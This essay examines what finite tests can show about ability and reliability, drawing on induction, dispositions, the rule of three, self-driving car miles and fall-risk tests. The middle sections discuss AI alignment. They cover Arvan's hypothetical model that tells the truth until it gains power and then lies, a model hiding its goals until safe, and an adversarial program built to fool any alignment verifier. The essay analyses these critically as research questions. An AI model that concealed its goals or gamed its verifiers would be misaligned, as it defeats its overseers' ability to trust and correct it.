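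Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that Goodman needs the two pairs of words to be perfectly symmetrical, and argues that this dependence defeats what is new in the riddle. With the walker, the symmetry is hard to maintain. Staying upright in May and in July uses the same muscles in the same way, whereas a change in June would need a cause. This is a good reason to expect her to stay upright, but it comes from knowing something about how people walk, not from the 20 walks alone.

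### Kripke on errors and large numbers

Philosophers often discuss Goodman's riddle together with an argument from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In it, a sceptic considers someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and suggests that by "+" she has always meant "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 5, not 125. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

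An obvious candidate is how she is disposed to answer. Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, quotes the version that Kripke attacked, on which meaning addition is being disposed to give the sum whenever someone asks for one. Kripke's objections can be set out like this:

1. If her dispositions made it true that she means addition, she would be disposed to give the correct sum of any two numbers.
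2. Some numbers are too large for her to grasp, so she has no disposition to give their sum.
3. With some smaller numbers she is disposed to make mistakes, for example by forgetting to carry a one.
4. Therefore her dispositions do not make it true that she means addition.

Kripke argues that she would give the correct sum with unlimited memory and no fatigue only if she already means addition. If she meant quaddition, a better memory would make her better at quadding. Berg (2025) quotes this reply in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*.

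This argument leaves open whether anyone can know her dispositions, since the sceptic could give us a list of the answers she would give in every circumstance and still ask which are mistakes. Berg emphasises that the challenge is to say what constitutes a fact about meaning, not how anyone could track it. By contrast, a tester who had a complete list of how the walker would fare would have nothing left to find out about her steadiness, because he decided beforehand what counts as a failure and does not have to infer it from her behaviour. Kripke's challenge becomes relevant if an account of ability refers to intentions, as Jaster's does. We would then have to say what makes it true that the walker intended to cross the room and not just half of it.

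Some recent dispositional accounts of meaning closely resemble proportional accounts of ability. Jared Warren holds that a speaker means addition if she is disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of relevant situations where nothing interferes with her thinking. The share of other answers must also approach zero as she makes more attempts. On this account, occasional slips count as errors.

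Berg objects that Warren's condition does not exclude every deviant rule. One such rule, "temporal quaddition", is to quad on prime-numbered attempts and add on all others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, making up 25% of the first 100 numbers but less than 8% of the first million. Someone who always adds therefore follows temporal quaddition in a share of attempts that approaches 100%, so Warren's condition does not distinguish the two rules. Similarly, a walker who fell on every prime-numbered walk would have a success rate approaching 100% but would still fall infinitely many times.

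Berg also thinks people can make systematic mistakes under good conditions. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may call both "elms" while knowing that the word applies to only one kind of tree. If her dispositions fixed her meaning, her word "elm" would mean "elm or beech", and she would be making no mistake. Berg concludes that dispositional accounts assume a standard of correctness without explaining it.

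Båve, who defends such an account, agrees that errors and large numbers refute the version Kripke discussed. He finds that version as implausible as the claim that nobody understands "prime" unless they can tell whether any given number is prime. His own account of the concept "and" requires only very simple inferences, such as the one from "snow is white and grass is green" to "snow is white". A person has the concept if she would make these inferences immediately whenever she considered them and had no motivating reason not to. Because neurons can misfire, Båve requires this to hold only sufficiently often. His account answers Kripke's two objections for a simple concept, but it is less clear that it would satisfy Berg, who wants to know what makes an answer correct.

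### Arvan on infinitely many misaligned functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies similar reasoning to large language models. His target is alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, asks us to compare two functions, or rules, that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date, all the evidence fits both. His argument is roughly this:

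1. A model can face endlessly many situations, and researchers can test it in only finitely many.
2. Whatever the results, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them as well as an aligned function does.
3. Therefore no amount of testing can show that the model has learned an aligned function.

Arvan thinks this also defeats attempts to examine a model's inner workings, since that evidence is finite too. In the academic paper behind the article, he goes further and concludes that misalignment is always more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

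The date in his example has since passed without any such takeover, which eliminates that function and leaves infinitely many with later dates. The same problem arises for everything else, not just models. Every observation of falling objects also fits the hypothesis that gravity will stop next year. Arvan proposes relying on police, military and social practices that deter misbehaviour, as we do with people. But our evidence that deterrence works on people is also finite, and it fits infinitely many hypotheses on which deterrence stops working tomorrow.

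*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a more modest lesson from the fact that incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. It treats this as a normal feature of reasoning from finite evidence, and recommends working out which explanations remain and what further evidence would separate them. This helps if researchers can check how the remaining explanations differ, but not if a function differs from the aligned one only in situations that nobody can safely create, the situations that worry Arvan most.

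### Why the number of rivals does not settle the probability

Arvan reasons that misalignment is probable because so many of the possible functions are misaligned. A small example makes this step easier to examine. Suppose there are only 30 possible walks, and each ends with the walker either upright or on the floor. A tester has watched 20 of them, and she stayed upright every time. The remaining ten can turn out in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. She stays upright on all ten in only one of these, and the other 1,023 include at least one fall.

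To turn this count into a probability, we need a prior, which is the probability we gave each pattern before any tests. If all patterns were equally likely, the chance that she would stay upright on all ten remaining walks would be 1 in 1,024, which looks like Arvan's conclusion. But she stays upright on the next walk in exactly half of the 1,024 patterns, so her chance of staying upright on that walk is one half. It would also be one half if she had fallen on all 20 tested walks. A tester who starts from this prior cannot learn anything about untested walks from tested ones, so no test results could have reassured him.

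*The Material Theory of Induction* reports that no calculus of inductive inference lets us learn anything substantial from new evidence if we start from a fully neutral state. So although a prior that treats every pattern alike may seem fair, anyone who wants to learn from tests has to regard some patterns as more likely than others.

One alternative is to treat all success rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This leads to the rule of succession, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n attempts, the probability of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 21/22 for the walker. If she succeeds again, the next probability is 22/23, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions from 21/22 to 30/31 gives 21/31 for success on all the remaining walks. The two priors compare as follows:

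| Claim, after 20 successes in 20 walks | All patterns equally likely | All success rates equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| She stays upright on the next walk | 1/2 (50%) | 21/22 (95%) |
| She falls at most once in the next ten | 11/1,024 (1%) | 28/31 (90%) |
| She stays upright on all of the next ten | 1/1,024 (0.1%) | 21/31 (68%) |
| She stays upright on every walk in an endless series | 0 | 0 |

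Under the rule of succession, the same 20 walks support a claim about the next walk strongly and a claim about all of the next ten less well. The probability of m further successes in a row is 21/(21 + m), which is 17% for 100 walks and 2% for 1,000. For an endless series the probability is zero, and it would still be zero if a million successes had been observed.

The zero probability of a perfect success rate comes from the prior. If all success rates are equally likely, a rate of exactly 100% is one point on a continuous range, so it has probability zero before any testing, and no evidence can raise it.

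In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed systems of inductive logic that avoid this result. He first divided the probability among statements about which kinds of things exist, and then considered their proportions. In a simplified version for the walker, either all her walks end upright, all end in falls, or some end each way. Suppose each possibility has a probability of one third, and all success rates are equally likely if the outcomes are mixed. Twenty successes rule out her always falling. They were certain if she always stays upright, but had a 1 in 21 chance if the outcomes are mixed. The probability that she always stays upright therefore rises from 33% to 95%, even for an endless series of walks.

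The result depends on the starting probability. A tester who initially gives the universal claim a probability of 1%, and the mixed possibility the other 99%, will give the universal claim only 17.5% after 20 successes, but 91% after 1,000. So testing can make a universal claim probable if its starting probability is above zero.

Hintikka's method does not answer Goodman, because it starts by dividing walks into those that end upright and those that end in falls, when it could have started with upfalls and fallups. If two claims imply the same test results, observing those results does not change the ratio of the claims' probabilities. A tester who thought the walker was a thousand times more likely to always stay upright than to start falling in June will still think so after any number of successful walks in May.

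But infinitely many surviving rivals can have a small combined probability. Suppose the universal claim has a probability of 1/2 before the tests. The hypothesis that the walker starts falling on her first walk has a probability of 1/4, the hypothesis that she starts on her second has 1/8, and each later one has half the probability of the one before, so the total, including the universal claim, is 1. After 20 successes, infinitely many hypotheses that she will start falling later still fit the results, but their combined probability is about a millionth of that of the universal claim.

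These weights were made up for convenience, and a defender of Arvan can propose others. He could argue that a walker has no reason to fall from June onwards, but a model with misaligned goals may have a reason to behave well until it is safe to stop. Arvan says that hiding such goals is the best way to achieve them. This seems to be his best argument, since it makes the worrying functions less arbitrary than "grue". But it requires evidence about how likely training is to produce a model with hidden goals, and counting functions doesn't provide that.

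### Certificates for every possible system

Computer scientists have turned some of these limits into theorems. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether any procedure could certify that an AI system is aligned with the force of a mathematical proof. Ideally, the procedure would have these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
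- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable, based on a theorem that assumes the procedure has to handle a sufficiently rich class of systems. For simple neural networks, the task is NP-hard, so no fast method handles every case unless P equals NP, contrary to a widely held conjecture in mathematics. For systems that can carry out any computation, no procedure works, however long it runs.

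The other theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. A procedure can try only finitely many inputs in a limited time. Agarwal assumes that, for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them although only one is aligned. The procedure has to give both the same verdict. If it certifies both, it is not sound, and if it rejects both, it is not complete.

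Agarwal's illustration also applies to robots. Suppose each robot falls on any floor whose friction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no higher than the robot's threshold. A robot is safe enough if it stays upright on at least 95% of the scale. A robot with a threshold of 0.04 is safe enough and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they behave differently only on floors between those values. A tester who uses no floor in that range cannot tell them apart.

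The proof of the second theorem assumes that the procedure learns about a system only by trying inputs, although Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself. A tester who could read the threshold in the robot's code would need no walks. Even without the code, a single walk on a floor with friction 0.05 would separate these two robots. Agarwal calculates that a sound procedure with n tests must wrongly reject a range of good systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. But the calculation assumes that the pass mark is set after the tester has chosen the floors, and in the worst place for the tester. A tester who knows the pass mark beforehand can test there.

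Agarwal also describes what remains possible if we give up one of the properties:

- Without tractability, existing solvers can give sound and complete answers about certain properties of bounded networks, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially.
- Without completeness, a procedure can quickly prove that a system behaves well within a limited range of inputs. For the walker, this might be every dry slope below ten degrees.
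- Without soundness, a tester can limit the probability of passing a bad system, which is how statistical confidence bounds work.

Agarwal tested a fast method that is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never proves a false claim but may fail to prove a true one. The claim was that a small network with 32 hidden units would output at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method proved this for regions covering up to 49% of the square, but not for the whole square. The network had reached 95% accuracy on a grid of points. If some of its errors lay inside the square, the full claim was false and no sound method could have proved it.

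### Arbitrary programs and given programs

The claim that no procedure works for systems capable of any computation rests on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result through the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. It also describes an adversarial model that would fool any verifier.

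Suppose someone claims that a program can recognise aligned models. We can then write a model that runs this verifier on the model's own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way.

This shows that every verifier fails on some program, but not that they all fail on the same one. For any given program, the correct answer is either yes or no, so either a procedure that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no is right about that program. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know which answer is correct, but they can often find out by reasoning. Someone who reads a program that doubles whole numbers can prove, without running it, that it never returns an odd number. Similarly, NP-hardness concerns how hard a family of problems can get, and a particular network may be easy to check. Whether anyone can prove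 that a walking robot will stay upright on a given range of floors depends on the robot and the floors.

Rice's theorem may not apply to the systems in question. Agarwal acknowledges that language models in use have a fixed limit on input length and work with finite precision, so they cannot perform every possible computation, and the theorem requires systems that can. Spelda and Stritecky likewise find that a result about censoring model output, which is based on Rice's theorem, is difficult to apply to real models. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* notes that a real computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states. One could in principle check them all, but this is hopeless in practice because a single kilobyte already allows about 10^2466 states.

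### From uncertainty to ignorance

A tester may know that the walker would stay upright even if he cannot be certain of it. Hume's second premise shows that the tester lacks this knowledge only if knowledge requires evidence that excludes every possibility of error. By that standard, nobody knows that the next slice of bread will be nourishing, which is why many philosophers reject it.

High probability isn't always enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million tickets has excellent reason to think she will lose, but most people would say she doesn't know it before the draw. So a 95% probability that the walker will stay upright next time doesn't by itself mean the tester knows she will.

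Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if he would not believe it if it were false. A belief about most walks can meet this condition even when a belief about every walk does not. Suppose the tester chose the 20 walks at random from the 10 billion combinations, with each equally likely. If the walker would fall on a third of them, her chance of staying upright on all 20 would have been only about 0.03%, so the tester would almost certainly have seen her fall. If she would fall on just one combination, she would almost certainly have passed all 20 tests, and he would have believed just as firmly that she never falls.

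## What a random sample of cases can show

A tester who picks walks at random can put an upper limit on how often the walker falls without knowing which walks make her fall. He could roll a ten-sided die once for each of the ten factors, which gives each of the 10 billion combinations the same chance of being picked. Suppose the walker would fall in a share p of them. The probability that she stays upright is then 1 − p on one randomly chosen walk and (1 − p)^n on n such walks. If p were 1%, her chance of completing 1,000 walks without a fall would be about 1 in 23,000.

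If she does get through all 1,000, the tester can rule out the values of p that would have made this very unlikely. By convention, he rules out those that would have given it a probability below 5%. The largest remaining value is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 walks without a fall, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the walker would fall in less than 0.3% of cases.

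Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report that none of their patients has died or had a certain complication. The paper credits the formula to the statistician Hanley and gives it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has seen no complications in 100 patients can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

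The 95% describes the method's reliability. If the walker fell in more than 0.3% of cases, fewer than one in twenty samples of 1,000 walks would contain no falls. To say that her failure rate has a 95% *probability* of being below 0.3%, the tester would also need a prior. The prior used in the rule of succession gives almost exactly the same limit, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have occurred.

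### How many tests, and out of how many cases

The number of possible cases doesn't appear in the formula. The formula allows the tester to draw the same walk twice; if he never repeats one, the number of cases matters slightly. Suppose the walker would fall in 0.3% of cases, and the tester tries 1,000 different walks chosen at random. The chance that he sees no falls is 4.96% if there are 10 billion cases and 4.95% if there are a million. The difference becomes noticeable only when he tests a large share of the cases. If there were 2,000 cases and he tried half of them, the chance would be 1.6%.

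A random sample can also show roughly how often the walker falls. If she falls on 50 of 1,000 random walks, the best estimate of her failure rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The tester can halve that margin by testing four times as many walks, no matter how many walks are possible.

It is different for the universal claim. Suppose the walker has one Achilles' heel among a million cases. A sample of 1,000 different walks would miss it 99.9% of the time, and to have a 95% chance of finding it the tester would have to try 950,000. So the fraction of cases tested, which matters so little for claims about most cases, is all that matters here. The following table gives the number of random walks without a fall that the tester needs for claims of different strength, at 95% confidence and with 10 billion possible cases:

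| Claim | Walks needed |
|---|---|
| She stays upright in at least 90% of cases | 29 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |
| At least 99.9999% | about 3 million |
| Every case | 9.5 billion |

The proportional accounts do not require the last of these claims for ordinary abilities. If staying upright in 90% of cases is enough to count as being able to walk, then staying upright in all of 29 randomly chosen cases is enough evidence of the ability by the usual statistical standard, although those are only about three billionths of the cases.

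### Very low failure rates

For some purposes, a failure rate of 0.3% is far too high. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They started from the American figure for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If we treat each mile as a trial, the rule of three gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

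Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that it is 20% lower than for human drivers. They did the same for reported injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

| What the test driving should show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
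| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing that they had a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe before people start using them. So many miles are needed because deaths are rare, not because roads vary. A car that only drove around one roundabout would need the same 275 million miles to show the same death rate there.

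Software that controls aircraft must meet much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this standard would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure probability.

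Butler and Finelli also considered correcting the errors found in testing and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 corrections, but finding the last of these errors would take about 340,000 years of testing. Errors that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first, so later errors take longer to find and correcting them helps less. In a command and control system described in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

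Software reliability can still be measured in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received only one input a month in use, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their strict standard. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini agree that measurement often works for modest requirements. Requiring a walker to stay upright 99.9% of the time is modest by these standards.

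### Small risks add up

Testers have to aim for very low failure rates because agents act many times. Suppose an acrobat has a 0.1% chance of falling each time she crosses a tightrope. Over 1,000 crossings, her chance of falling at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Yet a tester who watched her cross 3,000 times without a fall could claim only that her chance of falling is below roughly 0.1% per crossing. Aircraft have strict requirements for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini mention a common limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and even that gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure within 30 years.

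Adding up the upper limits from separate tests, however, gives too high a limit for the total risk. Suppose the walker crosses each of ten stretches of a path 1,000 times and never falls. The limit for each stretch is 0.3%, and the correct limit for the whole path is also 0.3%, not the sum of 3%. If the whole path carried a 3% risk, and falls on different stretches were independent, the chance of seeing no falls in all those tests would be less than one in a trillion. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining limits from the rule of three makes the result more pessimistic than the chosen 5% level.

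Accumulating risk also affects what a tester can know. Many philosophers think that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it is safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert (2022) uses the example of an acrobat to explain Timothy Williamson's distinction between two conceptions of safety. On the small-risk conception, a belief is safe if it is true in a high proportion of the nearby possible worlds in which the person holds it. On the no-risk conception, it must be true in all of them.

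Under the small-risk conception, a tester could safely believe of each of the 1,000 crossings that the acrobat will not fall, without safely believing that she will get through them all. This is awkward because the second belief follows logically from the others, and we usually think people can extend their knowledge by deduction. The no-risk conception avoids the problem but makes knowledge very hard to get, since a single nearby world in which she falls prevents it. Williamson's solution is that the belief must be true in all the *very nearest* worlds.

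A random sample is good evidence that the risk is small. It is much weaker evidence that there is no close risk, because it suggests that the acrobat would fall in few cases but doesn't show which ones. If she would fall in 0.1% of cases, these might all be crossings in a storm, which are remote possibilities on a calm evening. They might also include a crossing exactly like tonight's except that she places one foot a centimetre further to the left.

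Kikkert argues that something similar applies to exercising an ability. A translator with a small chance of error in each sentence may have a large chance of error somewhere in a long text, and if so, a flawless translation would be partly luck. Kikkert therefore holds that an agent exercises an ability only if she would also succeed in all the very nearest situations, meaning those at least as normal for the task as the actual one. Proportions still matter to how widely the agent can act, since a learner driver may park with good control today but be able to do so in few other circumstances. However, Kikkert's condition has trouble with the random variations in nerves and muscles discussed with Vetter's 99% object. If such a variation could trip the walker in normal conditions, she would not be exercising her ability even on the walks she completes, unless we call the variation abnormal.

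### How the assumptions can fail

The rule of three depends on conditions that testers often cannot meet. O'Reilly's textbook summary, *Case Summary*, states that the trials must be independent and have a constant probability of failure. To apply the result to cases outside the sample, testers also have to draw cases at random from the right distribution.

Random sampling is difficult because some cases are hard to arrange. The tester may draw a walk down an icy ramp in a gale and reasonably refuse to send the walker on it. If he skips 5% of the walks he draws and she stays upright on 1,000 others, he can say that she falls on less than 0.3% of the kinds of walk he was willing to test. She might fall on all the rest, so his upper limit for the whole set is about 5.3%, and more tests of the easier walks will never bring it below 5%.

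Even a perfectly random sample only supports claims about the distribution it came from. Rolling the die gives every combination equal weight, but that is itself a choice, and the walker will meet some combinations more often than others in daily life. Suppose she never falls on dry floors but falls on 5% of walks on wet ones. If 1% of the test walks are on wet floors, her failure rate is 0.05%, and she has a 61% chance of completing 1,000 walks without a fall. If she then takes a job at a fish market where 60% of her walks are on wet floors, her failure rate rises to 3%.

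The tester can still put a limit on her failure rate in daily life if he knows how different the two distributions are. If no kind of walk is more than ten times as common in daily life as in the test, her failure rate in daily life is at most ten times the rate in the test. The factor for wet floors at the fish market is 60, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 18%, which is valid but not very helpful. Littlewood and Strigini found that software testers were worse off. They write that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" of an environment well enough to predict reliability there from tests in another. They also write that software failures usually come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress. With a person, one can often assume that someone who manages slopes of 10 and 20 degrees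 will manage 15. A tester who samples at random needs an assumption like this only to draw conclusions beyond the distribution he sampled.

Walks may also not be independent. Suppose the walker makes 100 walks on each of ten days, and has an inner-ear problem that makes her fall constantly on some days and never on others. If all 1,000 walks succeed, the tester has still sampled only ten days, and can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of her days are bad. If she made the walks on 1,000 randomly chosen days and never fell, he could lower that bound to 0.3%.

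Finally, the agent must not change. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and notes that their argument depends on both the system and the way people use it staying the same. A walker gets older, and a company may update a robot's software every month. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a correction can introduce a new error worse than the old one, so testers need a long period without failures after each correction before they can be confident again. Butler and Finelli add that if the probability of failure varies over time, testers must estimate it separately for each time of interest, which takes even more tests. The standard of comparison can change too. Kalra and Paddock report that American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers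 at the start of a long test might not match them at the end.

### When the observer's own behaviour affects what he sees

Drawing cases at random is especially hard when one agent has to learn about another by interacting with it. The other agent's behaviour depends on what the observer does, so the observer may see only the behaviour that his own habits bring out. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a statistical test for this situation. The observer has a hypothesis that assigns a probability to each of the other agent's possible actions at every step, given everything that has happened so far. The test uses the hypothesis to generate artificial sequences of actions and scores how well each sequence fits the hypothesis. It then compares these scores with the score of the actions the agent took. The observer rejects the hypothesis if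 the agent's sequence would be too unusual under it, with a p-value below 0.01.

Unlike many statistical methods, this one doesn't require a rival hypothesis. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that an observer who only ranks hypotheses by probability can find the best of them without learning whether any is true.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on simulated agents that chose actions according to random probabilities and ignored what the observer did. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, giving the observer a true hypothesis in half of them and a false one in the rest. With most ways of scoring, the test gave the right verdict at close to 100% of the steps, even when the agents had 20 actions to choose from. It did very badly at rejecting false hypotheses when the score depended only on how often each action occurred overall, because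 all the random agents eventually used every action about equally often, so these frequencies barely distinguished one agent from another.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then used agents that adapted to the observer in 78 simple two-player games. The test was still generally good at accepting true hypotheses, but had mixed results at rejecting false ones. Some of these agents followed decision trees, in which each branch depends on the observer's earlier moves. An observer who never makes a certain move never sees the branches that follow it, and so can't detect that a hypothesis is wrong if it is wrong only about those branches. When the observer acted at random, accuracy improved a great deal, particularly for the decision trees. It remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two networks could differ so little that the observer would have needed far more evidence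 to distinguish them.

The neural networks fail in the less worrying way, since a hypothesis that is slightly wrong everywhere still predicts well. It is worse for a hypothesis to be badly wrong about an unseen branch, because it may predict perfectly until the observer does something new. For example, nurses who always offer the walker an arm on the stairs could watch her for months without learning how she manages alone.

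### Whether a few random tests find most of what there is

The formula behind the rule of three implies that a tester needs 4,603 random tests for a 99% chance of finding a fault that affects one case in a thousand. Menzies and Cukic, in *Intelligent Testing can be Very Lazy*, call such estimates grossly inflated because the formula ignores the regularities in real programs. They note that most published evaluations of expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists) used 50 tests or fewer.

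Part of the evidence is that programs encounter only a small fraction of the cases they could handle. One medical expert system had about 10^14 possible states, but the inputs it received in a year fit in a table of 4,000 rows. Another system received only 857 different inputs in 355 days, and 26 carefully selected inputs covered 99% of the others.

Menzies and Cukic also compared random and thorough searches. Their programs searched a given theory, such as one about how hormones interact, for explanations of as many known observations as possible. One program worked through every possible chain of reasoning, and the other followed a few random ones. Where both could finish, the random search explained 98% as many observations as the thorough one, and 6 random attempts did as well as 50. Drawing on earlier work on scheduling problems, Menzies and Cukic suggest that a few "control" variables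 may determine most of the others, so a handful of tests would reveal nearly everything the program does.

This is good evidence that a few tests can reveal most of a program's usual behaviour, but it doesn't show that the formula is wrong. If a fault affects one randomly drawn case in a thousand, 40 random tests have about a 4% chance of finding it, however regular the program is. Regularity helps only if it makes such faults less common or helps the tester work out where to look. The 26 inputs in the second example were in the right place because someone chose them after examining the others. A search that finds 98% of what there is to find can easily miss a rare failure in the remaining 2%. Menzies and Cukic acknowledge this through a fictional engineer called Earnest, who warns that average-case results are inappropriate for safety-critical systems, where the exceptions can be disastrous.

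The same applies to people. If slope and friction almost entirely determined whether the walker stays upright, the other eight factors would hardly matter. A tester who knew this could replace 10 billion cases with 100, one for each combination of the ten slopes and ten levels of friction. But he could not learn it just by watching her complete 100 random walks, because she might equally have completed them if a rare combination of tiredness and poor light would make her fall.

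## What tests of people show about walking and conduct

Doctors and physiotherapists usually have only a few minutes and a corridor in which to test a patient's walking. They cannot take a random sample of all the walks she might do, so they watch one easy walk and try to predict from it how she will manage at home. Many clinics use the Timed Up and Go test. The patient stands up from an armchair, walks at a comfortable pace to a line three metres away, turns, walks back and sits down. She wears her usual shoes, uses her stick if she has one, and gets one practice run before the clinician times her.

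The clinician measures time because falls are rare. About 30% of people aged 65 and over fall each year. If a woman who takes 1,000 walks a year has a 30% chance of falling at least once, and every walk is equally risky, her chance of falling on any one walk is about 1 in 2,800. Even someone at high risk will almost never fall during the test. Clinicians assume that weak legs and poor balance make people both slower and more likely to fall, so they use slowness as a sign of risk.

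### How well a short walk predicts falls

A common rule treats anyone who takes 13.5 seconds or longer on the Timed Up and Go test as being at high risk of falling. The cut-off comes from a study of 15 older people who had fallen and 15 who had not. In that study, the cut-off identified 80% of those who had fallen and none of the others. Barry, Galvin and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Timed Up and Go test a useful predictor of risk*, found 25 studies that timed people first and recorded their falls afterwards. They could pool the data from ten of these, with 2,314 participants.

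The results were much worse than in the original study. The cut-off had put 31% of the people who later fell at high risk, which is the test's sensitivity. It had also put 26% of those who did not fall at high risk, so the test's specificity, the share of them it had put at low risk, was 74%. Barry and colleagues also compared the times without using a cut-off. In about 57% of pairs of one person who fell and one who did not, the person who fell had the slower time, which is only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

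Thrane, Joakimsen and Thornquist (2007), in *The association between timed up and go test and history of falls*, give some idea of why. They timed 974 people in Norway and asked about falls in the previous year. Men who had fallen took 13.0 seconds on average and men who had not took 11.1, but the times of those who had fallen varied so much (standard deviation 7.8 seconds) that the two groups overlapped heavily. Reviewers still disagree about the test. *Predicting falls in older adults*, a review of reviews, covers 13 that discussed the test. Three were favourable, five were unfavourable, and the rest were unclear or had no usable data.

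More recent studies have attached motion sensors to people's waists, backs or feet, usually while they went about their daily lives. Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of wearable devices in predicting falls in older adults*, pooled 20 such studies with 3,569 participants, and found a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 89%. To compare the two methods, suppose that 300 people in a group of 1,000 will fall in the next year:

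| Out of 1,000 people, of whom 300 will fall | Timed Up and Go, 13.5 seconds | Wearable sensors |
|---|---|---|
| People correctly put at high risk | 93 | 165 |
| People wrongly put at high risk | 182 | 77 |
| Share of the high-risk group who fall | 34% | 68% |
| Share of the low-risk group who fall | 29% | 18% |

A clinician who used only the timed walk would learn very little, since people rated low risk would fall almost as often as people rated high risk. The sensors separate the groups much better, though they still miss 135 of the 300.

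The comparison probably overstates how well the sensors predict falls. The two sets of studies involved different people, and results varied greatly from one sensor study to another. Studies with fewer than 100 participants also reported better predictions than larger ones. Mou and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a statistical model picks up accidental features of the people it was built on and so predicts less well for others. Few of the studies had tested their models on a separate group. *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention in Older People* reports that measurements of daily walking often predict falls better than clinical measures alone, but calls for checks on other populations and devices. For people with Parkinson's disease, *Determining Falls Risk in People with Parkinson's Disease Using Wearable Sensors* found that sensors did better than the usual clinical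 assessments, and that models combining the two did better still.

### Why a flat floor is a poor guide

The corridor is flat, dry and well lit, so the test covers only a small fraction of the 10 billion combinations of slope, friction, load and the other factors. It also leaves out much of what makes people fall. *Older persons' experiences with wearable sensor-based fall risk screening in free-living conditions* lists poor vision, depression, dementia and fear of falling among the risk factors, and notes that most falls happen in or near people's homes. Barry and colleagues add medication and illness. A patient may walk steadily in the clinic and then fall that night on the way to an unlit bathroom after taking a sleeping pill.

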